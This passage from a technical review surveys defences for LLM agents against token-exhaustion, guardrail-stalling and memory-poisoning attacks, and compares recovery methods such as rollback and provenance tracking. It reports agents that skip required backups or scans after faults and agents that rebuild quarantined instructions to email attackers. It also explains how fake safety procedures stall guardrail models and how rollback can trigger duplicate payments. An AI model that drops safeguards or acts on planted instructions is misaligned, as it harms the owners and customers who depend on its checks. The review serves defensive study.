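5. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the harness may rebuild a clean context and try again. These attempts draw on a separate pool that holds 10% of the total budget, and the harness never refills it. A task gets at most three such attempts.

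The accounting guarantees the overall limit. If $H$ is the total budget, $S$ the tokens already used, $P$ the tokens reserved for calls in progress and $A$ everything still unspent, then at all times

$$H=S+P+A$$

A call that reserves 20,000 tokens moves them from $A$ to $P$. If it uses 8,000, those move to $S$ and the other 12,000 return to $A$. As long as the provider enforces the output limit, no call can use more than it reserved, so $S$ can't exceed $H$. In Khan's tests, that assumption fails for some reasoning models.

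Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of mostly customer service work. The comparison agent had the same map of subtasks but none of the enforcement. Without an attack, the system made little difference. With Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the protected agent completed 86% and the comparison agent 83%.

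The table shows the strongest version of each attack on the Qwen agents.

| Attack | Tokens per task, unprotected | Tokens per task, protected | Effect of protection on tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 percentage points lower |
| Four extra messages of 128 KiB each | 274,700 | 212,800 | 43% instead of 57% |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 48% instead of 43% |

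The protection clearly helped against the single huge result. Against the extra messages, it cut token use by 22.5% but also completed fewer tasks. Total tokens divided by completed tasks came to about 495,000 with the protection and 482,000 without it, so the owner saved no tokens per completed task. The extra-message attack was also unusually favourable to the attacker, because the experiment labelled the hostile messages as coming from the user. The false timeouts were a mild attack, with at most four per task.

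Across all attack strengths, the protected agent completed between 55% and 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and between 21% and 31% without it. A limit that only stops the agent would therefore have protected the budget but left most tasks unfinished.

The design suits a business that can write down its tasks in advance and check the results in a database. An agent doing open-ended research has no such record. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't tamper with the harness or its records, which would be false for an agent with free access to its own settings, like the agents in the live trial.

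### Exhausting the guardrail

Many agents now rely on a second model, called a guardrail, to approve each action before the harness carries it out. The guardrail reads what the agent has read, so hostile text can reach it too. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, used such text to keep guardrails analysing for so long that the agents could not get on with their work. (This is a different group from the one that wrote *Beyond Max Tokens*.)

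Zhou and colleagues attacked guardrails with text that looked like an extension of the guardrail's own safety procedure, adding risks to consider and evidence to weigh. It made eight models write 13 to 63 times as much analysis as usual. Earlier attacks tried to distract models with puzzles, which guardrails mostly ignored. Six earlier methods increased the amount of analysis by at most 20% on the model used for comparison. A filter trained to detect prompt injection scored the hostile text below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably because it read like ordinary safety guidance.

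A time limit on guardrail checks is the obvious remedy, but the harness must then either block or allow any action whose check times out. The researchers tested both options on a shopping website with ten tasks and a limit of 30 seconds per check. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks. Under attack, when the harness blocked every action whose check timed out, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. When the harness allowed those actions, the agent completed six tasks but submitted a payment that the guardrail had not approved.

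The difference between five tasks and three is too small to measure the loss of service precisely, but the blocked actions show how the loss occurs. A harness could use different defaults for different actions, such as allowing a search but blocking a payment. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this compromise because they applied a single default to every action.

When several agents share a guardrail, a slow check on one can delay the others. In one test, a single check took more than 12 minutes, other agents waited about two minutes, and the system's throughput fell by 23%. The four checks in the harness avoid this particular weakness because they compare numbers and don't interpret text.

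Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable guardrails are more vulnerable because they follow the false procedure more faithfully, but the paper's results are mixed. On the shopping site, the attack slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 but DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, by a factor of only 6.9. Both models are old, so neither figure is a good guide to the guardrails in current products.

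Against coding agents, the hostile text was most effective in a project's README file, which agents tend to read early. There it increased the reasoning per action by an average of 25.9 times. A time limit can shorten each check, but every later session that reads the file is affected until someone removes the text.

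## Tests of quarantine, rollback and reset

Limits on steps and spending leave the hostile text in place. The owner still has to find it, remove it and repair whatever the agent did because of it. Researchers have tested parts of that repair. Records of where each memory came from helped in several tests, and one harness restores an agent's memory along with its files. None of these systems can take back an email or a payment, and an attacker could use some of them to attack the agent.

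### The order of a recovery

Security teams usually contain a break-in before they clean up after it. For an agent, that gives seven steps:

1. Stop new actions. The owner pauses the harness and its scheduled jobs, and ends background processes from outside. Asking the agent to do this isn't enough, because it may report that it has stopped a process that is still running.
2. Preserve evidence. The owner copies the transcript, memory, files, settings and logs to a place where the agent can't write. Deleting a bad note first would destroy the wording needed to search for copies of it.
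3. Isolate suspect state. Quarantine keeps a suspect note for inspection but stops the harness from loading it.
4. Find what derived from it, including summaries, later notes, new jobs and messages to other people.
5. Restore a checkpoint from before the damage, or start again from a trusted minimum.
6. Check the result by giving the agent ordinary tasks in a new session and by inspecting its files directly.
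7. Return permissions a few at a time, starting with permission to read.

An owner who restores a checkpoint before finding the derived copies may put one of them back.

### A poisoned note found three days later

Suppose an agent sends invoices for a small company, and the harness saves a checkpoint every night. Monday night's checkpoint is clean. On Tuesday the agent reads an email in which a supplier falsely claims that the owner has suspended all invoicing, and it saves the claim as a note. Tuesday night's checkpoint contains the note.

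On Wednesday the agent correctly records a customer's new address. Later that day the harness compacts the conversation, and the summary keeps the statement that the owner has suspended invoicing but doesn't mention the supplier. On Thursday the agent schedules a daily job that deletes draft invoices and emails a customer to say that no payment is due. The owner notices on Friday.

| Repair | Poisoned note | Summary | Scheduled job | Good work lost |
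|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chat | Loads again | Gone, unless the harness saved it as a memory | Keeps running | The current conversation |
| Deleting the note | Gone | Stays in the open conversation | Keeps running | None |
| Rollback to Tuesday night | Comes back | Gone | Gone only if the checkpoint covers the scheduler | Everything since Tuesday night, including the new address |
| Rollback to Monday night | Gone | Gone | Gone only if the checkpoint covers the scheduler | Everything since Monday night |
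| Full rebuild | Gone | Gone | Gone, unless it runs on a remote service | Everything the agent had learned |

After any of the five repairs, the customer still believes that no payment is due, and the supplier's email is still in the mailbox, where the agent may read it again and save the same note. Correcting the agent in words would be even less effective, since the agents in the MemFlow experiment went back to a planted preference after the user had corrected them.

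The owner does best by combining repairs. After ending the job and copying the evidence, the owner can restore Monday's checkpoint, add back the new address by hand, move the supplier's email to where the agent can't read it, and write to the customer. The owner can then run a test invoice in a new session to check whether the agent still acts on the false claim.

El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, trained a small language model to choose between rollback and calling a person. If the agent only read information and its mistake was a one-off, the system rolls back the conversation. If the hostile source is still there, the system also gives the agent a record of what went wrong, because the agent would otherwise read the same text and repeat the mistake. If the agent changed anything outside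 itself, as this one did, the system calls a person. The team plans for a later version to reverse some of those changes automatically.

To find where the trouble began, the system starts at a step that a separate detector has marked suspicious and reads the record backwards until it finds several steps in a row that fit the task. This assumes that an agent that strays from its task does not return to it. In the invoice case, Wednesday's address update would look normal, so the search could stop there and leave Tuesday's note in place.

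### MemLineage and the descendants of a note

A record of which memories led to which others would avoid that mistake. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, built a memory system that keeps one. Every entry carries a digital signature from whoever wrote it and a list of the entries that the agent had in its context at the time. Each entry also has a trust score: 0 for trusted material such as the user's own words, 1 for text derived from trusted material, 2 for text derived from untrusted material, and 3 for outside content. A new entry $c$ inherits its score from its parents $p$:

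$$\mathrm{trust}(c)=\max_{p}\ \mathbf{1}[w(p,c)>\tau]\cdot \mathrm{trust}(p)$$

The weight $w$ estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry, and the threshold $\tau$ determines which parents count. In the invoice case, the supplier's email scores 3. If the weights are high enough, the note inherits the 3 from the email and the summary inherits it from the note, even though the agent wrote and properly signed both.

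The threshold has to be low because influence fades along a chain. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker, so the fifth has a weight of about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, that link would not count, and an entry with no other strong parent would become trusted again. They conclude that a chain of five needs a threshold of 0.10 or less.

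The simplest way to set the weights is to assign a weight of 1 to everything the agent had just read. This never misses a recorded parent, but it marks many unaffected notes as untrusted. An attacker might exploit this by repeatedly getting a harmless-looking page into the agent's context, so that a growing share of the agent's useful memory loses its authority.

When the agent requests a sensitive action, such as sending money, the harness checks the scores of the memories behind the request. It can block the action, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace an untrusted value with one from a trusted source. Deleting a memory adds a deletion record to the log and keeps proof of the original entry, which the owner can use as evidence.

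Ouyang and Hou compared three set-ups in a scripted test without a live model. With no defence, all three kinds of memory attack succeeded. Signatures alone stopped only the attack in which an unregistered writer planted the memory. MemLineage stopped all three, including one in which the agent had rewritten the hostile text. These results show that the rules work as designed, but a scripted test doesn't give a success rate for real use.

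The tests with live models were small. In one, the agent summarised an untrusted document and recalled the summary in a later session. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. Another test used six pairs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, each combining a banking task with an attack. The undefended agent completed two tasks and carried out one attack. With blocking, it completed four tasks and carried out no attacks.

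Replacing untrusted values raised the number of completed tasks to five, again with no successful attacks. But the trusted values, such as the correct recipient of a payment, came from the benchmark's own answers. A business would need an equally reliable source, for example invoices fetched directly from its bank.

MemLineage would probably have stopped the invoice agent from scheduling its job or writing to the customer, if the owner had marked both actions as sensitive. It would do less to prevent the agent from refusing to send invoices, because an agent that refuses makes no request for the harness to check. The harness does label the note as untrusted when showing it to the model, which might make the model less likely to follow it. Ouyang and Hou tested attacks that caused unwanted actions, so their results don't show whether the label is enough to prevent a refusal.

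The same records can help after an attack. *memorywire* (2026), a common format for recording what agents do with their memories, comes with a recovery test called PurgeBench. The test plants 30 hostile entries of five kinds in a memory store, applies a repair, and measures the share of poison removed, the share of useful memory kept, and how well the store resists the poison coming back. The score is the harmonic mean of the first two multiplied by the third. Doing nothing and wiping everything both score zero. A repair that removed all the poison permanently but kept only half of the useful memory would score about 0.67.

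Records of each entry's source helped recovery most in this test. OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored 0.036 when its detectors were used for repair. It looks for injected commands and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible false facts, like the claim about invoicing. PurgeBench and memorywire have the same developers, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

### SMSR and the limits of signatures

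The agent in the invoice case wrote the false note itself, so a defence that checks only who wrote each memory would not catch it. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, measured this effect using 15 questions about an invented company's policies. Signatures cut the success rate of notes inserted directly into the database from 93–100% to zero. Notes that came through the agent's normal writing process had valid signatures, and the attack still succeeded at least 93% of the time.

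Sharma therefore added a vote. The harness retrieves 20 relevant memories, picks five at random and has the agent answer from those alone. It does this five times. A second model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label decides which answer the user receives.

If one of the 20 memories is poisoned, the chance that a random set of five leaves it out is

$$\frac{\binom{19}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}}=0.75$$

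The poison therefore has a 0.25 probability of appearing in each answer's set. For a malicious majority, it has to appear in at least three of the five sets, which happens 10.4% of the time. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. In another 150 trials, an attacker planted the memory by talking to the agent, and the defence cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds entries. The calculated limit rises to 40% with two poisoned memories among the 20 and 68% with three. In a smaller store with ten honest memories, one poisoned memory succeeded 37.8% of the time and three succeeded 92.7% of the time. A vote would offer little protection against an attack like Zombie Agents, which filled nearly half of the top search results with malicious entries.

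Correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. This is weak evidence that accuracy dropped, because the 80 ordinary trials covered four set-ups. If Sharma divided them equally, the difference is one question in 20. A more certain drawback is that every question needs ten model calls instead of one.

Changing the signing key also invalidates every earlier memory. Sharma recommends changing it every 30 to 90 days, so an owner who did this without re-signing the old memories would regularly erase what the agent knew.

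The labels may be hard to reproduce outside the experiment because each test question had a known right answer and a known false one. A company has no list of such answers for the questions its staff will ask. If a model could recognise a false company policy by itself, the vote would be unnecessary.

### A-MemGuard and memories that disagree

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes how A-MemGuard (2025) compares the reasoning that each retrieved memory leads to, flags memories whose reasoning diverges from the rest, and stores each failure as a lesson for later. *MemForm* (2026) tested an adapted version that quarantines a memory when its divergence score exceeds 0.5. The check needs other memories for comparison, so a memory that the harness retrieves alone bypasses it. This could happen when an agent has only one note about invoicing.

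According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard works against a few poisoned entries but fails when an attacker fills the store with forged entries that agree with one another. The genuine memories are then in the minority and look like outliers. If the system quarantined them and turned them into warnings, the defence itself would damage the agent's memory.

Sharma compared SMSR with a simplified version of A-MemGuard, and the attack succeeded against the simplified version 3.8% of the time. This version answers each question with and without memory, and discards the memory if the answers differ. The model could know the invented company's policies only from memory, so a true memory would presumably have changed the answer and been discarded too. The comparison scored only attacks, so the low rate may partly reflect an agent that ignores its memory.

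### Six defences against a delayed email

Leong's memory experiment, in which agents copied an attacker into a later email, also tested six defences on nine open-weight models, in 5,040 runs that included some without an attack or a defence. Two defences checked only the user's request, so they missed the hostile text, which came from a company document. Two others checked the retrieved documents, one with a classifier that Leong had built from 60 examples and the other with a small language model, but both let the document through. Three frontier models flagged it when Leong tried them as judges.

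The fifth defence added security rules to the system prompt, including a ban on sending email to addresses that the user hadn't provided in that session. The attack still succeeded in 77.8% of runs. The stored note presented the attacker's instruction as a compliance requirement, and most of the models followed it instead of the new rules.

Only the sixth defence, Memory Sandbox, worked in the main experiment. It removes the agent's tool for reading saved facts but still lets the agent see the facts' names. With this defence, the attack failed in every run on eight of the nine models. The ninth, QwQ-32B, went from never emailing the attacker to always doing so, but Leong couldn't reproduce that result after restarting the system.

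In a separate test, three other models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI got around the sandbox by finding the original document again and rebuilding the instruction from it. They emailed the attacker in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. An owner who quarantines a bad note but leaves its source in the mailbox faces the same risk. The sandbox also blocks every legitimate fact in memory, so it suits a short investigation better than daily use.

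### SafeHarness and its checkpoints

Once a defence has missed an attack, the harness needs a way back. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeHarness*, combined four layers of protection: filtering what the agent reads, checking each proposed action, limiting its tools and restoring earlier state. (This is not the Lin group that wrote *BAGEN*.) Recovery works as follows:

1. Every three steps, the harness saves the files, the length of the history and the agent's memory store.
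2. Fixed rules score each proposed action. The harness allows low-risk actions, blocks high-risk ones and sends the rest to a judge model.
3. If the judge is uncertain, a further check asks whether the user's request or an injected instruction caused the action.
4. If the further check finds an injection, the harness restores the latest checkpoint and removes one level of privilege. The first level removes destructive tools, the second also removes network access, the third also removes the ability to run programs, and the fourth leaves only reading.
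5. After five safe actions in a row, the harness gives back one level.

Saving memory with the files lets a rollback remove a poisoned note that restoring the files alone would leave in place. But the latest checkpoint is clean only if the harness detects the attack within about three steps. The owner in the invoice case would need a checkpoint from several days earlier, so the harness would have to keep old checkpoints that long.

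Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of risky requests, using simulated tools and five types of attack. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-Chat on three kinds of harness.

| Harness | Successful attacks, unprotected / protected | Tasks with a meaningful response when there was no attack, unprotected / protected | Actions blocked when there was no attack |
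|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent (ReAct) | 49.2% / 26.4% | 97.5% / 96.0% | 174 |
| Agent with a critic | 39.4% / 20.2% | 81.5% / 69.5% | 118 |
| Agent that learns skills | 60.9% / 38.0% | 98.0% / 98.0% | 212 |

Attacks succeeded much less often with the protection, but many still worked. The agent with stored skills was especially vulnerable to false conversation history, which still succeeded in 54% of runs, down from 70%.

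Some of the blocked actions in the last column were blocked correctly. The right response in 63% of the full benchmark's tasks is to refuse, so the harness should block some actions even when nobody is attacking. The agent with a critic showed the clearest sign of lost usefulness, with a meaningful response rate 12 percentage points lower.

These figures combine the effects of all four layers, so we can't tell from them how much rollback contributed. The single agent also had at most five steps per task, which left little time to detect an attack, roll back and then complete five safe actions. The experiment therefore probably did little to test the return of privileges. Longer tasks would test recovery better.

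### What rollback repeats

Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's record of what it has done, but the outside world stays as it is. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how this can make an agent pay someone twice:

1. A user asks the agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank completes the transfer.
2. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent.
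3. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer.
4. The agent has no record of paying, so it tries again with a new reference number. The bank sees a new payment and sends another $500.

Banks and other services often use reference numbers to reject duplicates. This assumes that a program will repeat a request exactly, but a language model may write it slightly differently each time, even with its randomness set to zero. Bob can crash the agent again after the second payment, and each transfer will look legitimate in the bank's records.

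Zheng and colleagues tested this in a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without a restore. This is convincing evidence that restoring caused the duplicates, but only for one model and one set-up.

They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found none that guaranteed an outside action would happen exactly once. Users and developers had reported at least 45 related problems, including emails that CrewAI sent again and tools that LangGraph ran twice after resuming. Google warns in its agent toolkit documentation that rewinding can't undo outside effects. Some of the reports concern ordinary retries or tools that ran twice without a restore, so they are better evidence of weak protection against duplicates than of attacks through rollback.

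A dishonest employee could also use rollback to reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, and the agent deletes it. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete Bob's data instead. In the experiment, the attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. It failed when the server also kept a list of used approvals.

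The proposed remedy, ACRFence, would keep a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request had the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent would receive the earlier result without repeating the action. If something important had changed, such as the recipient, the system would block the request until someone approved it as a new branch of the work. ACRFence would also warn the agent before it tried to use an approval a second time.

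Zheng and colleagues have not built the system, and they acknowledge that the model doing the comparison could make mistakes or be manipulated by an attack. A harness could handle the simple case without a model by creating the reference number itself and storing it outside the checkpoint, so that the bank would recognise the second request. With either approach, Bob's service could still crash the agent again when the agent asks for the receipt, so the owner would keep the money but the task might never finish.

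Logs like this one would also help the owner in the invoice case, because they would still list the message to the customer after a rollback erased it from the agent's own history.

### Safeguards that disappear during recovery

An agent can also cause damage while recovering from a failure unrelated to memory. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that required a safety step first, such as backing up a file before editing it or scanning a report before uploading it. The attacker makes the safety step fail for a while, for example by using up a scanning service's shared quota. The agent then looks for another way to finish the task and may skip the safety step.

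The experiment covered seven models and 756 runs. Agents dropped a safeguard after the failure in 41 of 249 runs where the researchers targeted the safety step, and in 9 of 247 runs with random faults. In 39 of those 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so a user who checked only the result would not notice the missing safeguard.

Even without faults, agents went ahead without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a fault, but only because it often skipped them from the start.

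The file tasks matter most for recovery because the protection missing from them was a copy of the original. If an attacker disables the backup service and the agent keeps editing, a later rollback may not have the copy it needs. Agents dropped the backup in 8 of the 84 runs with a targeted fault.

Repeated failures made some models more likely to drop their safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped them in 7 of 36 runs after one failure, 16 after two and 20 after three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, dropping them in 13, 10 and 11 runs. In 68 runs of this second experiment, agents went ahead even after a verification tool correctly reported that the protection was missing.

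Ma and colleagues built ARGUS, a system that enforces the safeguards from outside the model. It keeps a list of conditions for each sensitive action and checks them immediately before the action takes effect, whichever tool the agent uses. For example, the agent may replace a failed backup service with an ordinary copy command, as long as it copies the file before changing it. The agent can also submit a recovery plan, which ARGUS first tests on copies of the files.

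In a test with four models, agents lost a required protection 97 times without ARGUS and never in 576 planned runs with it. However, blocking unsafe actions left some work unfinished. When the safety service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 when ARGUS also explained which conditions were missing and how to meet them. With the same explanations, DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 tasks to 35 of 35. An attacker who can disable a scanner can therefore stop much of an agent's work if the harness only blocks unsafe actions, but much less if it also offers a safe alternative.

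A restored agent may also hold permissions that someone has since withdrawn. Ma and colleagues used scripted actions to test two versions of ARGUS. The version that relied on permissions from the start of the session accepted all 112 actions based on outdated permissions, while the version that rechecked permissions before each action rejected all 112. Rechecking would probably also catch many attempts to reuse an old approval after a rollback, if the server records when each approval has been used.

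### Endless resets and the case for retry limits

If certain text reliably triggers a reset, an attacker can use that text to keep the agent from working. Bob's service does this by crashing the agent after every payment. A hostile page could do the same if the agent's task requires reading it, because the agent would open it again after each reset.

SafeHarness has a similar weakness. Four unsafe verdicts are enough to reduce an agent from full privileges to read-only access, and it then needs 20 safe actions to regain them all. An attacker who could provoke an unsafe-looking request every few steps might keep the agent read-only indefinitely. None of these requests would need to succeed, because their detection triggers the restrictions. SafeHarness also discards up to three steps of work after each confirmed injection. Lin and colleagues leave the study of attackers who probe the system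 over many sessions to future work.

The evidence for this worry is still indirect. Zheng and colleagues describe a chain of crashes and restores, and their trials show that a restored agent repeats its payment. None of these experiments measured how long an attacker could keep an agent resetting, or how much ordinary work the agent lost.

There is better evidence that unlimited retries are wasteful. When MemLineage removed untrusted text and let the agent try again, the harness refused an average of 5.17 requests per banking task, because the model kept repeating the attacker's instruction. Replacing the bad value instead reduced refusals to 0.33 per task, and the agent completed one more task. Ouyang and Hou conclude that a generic retry keeps the agent safe but is a poor way to recover.

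A few retries are still useful because they fix most accidental failures. If a temporary fault clears up 80% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds with a probability of $1-0.2^3$, or 99.2%. No number of retries will help if a hostile page causes the failure every time. In the Bounded Autonomy tests, agents under attack finished far more work with a few recovery attempts per task than with none.

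The harness has to keep the retry count outside the state it restores. Otherwise each rollback would reset the count to zero and the retry limit would never apply. The same goes for the log of completed payments and the list of pages that caused trouble.

When the agent reaches the limit, the harness should stop the task, keep the evidence and call a person. An attacker who can cause three failures can still stop the task, but the limit caps the bill and the number of duplicate payments. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped its safeguards in more than half of the runs with three failures, so even this limit may be too high for a model like it. The harness should therefore enforce the safeguards itself, as ARGUS does. If the harness also quarantines the page or service involved in the first failure, the second attempt is more likely to succeed, provided the task can be done without that page or service.
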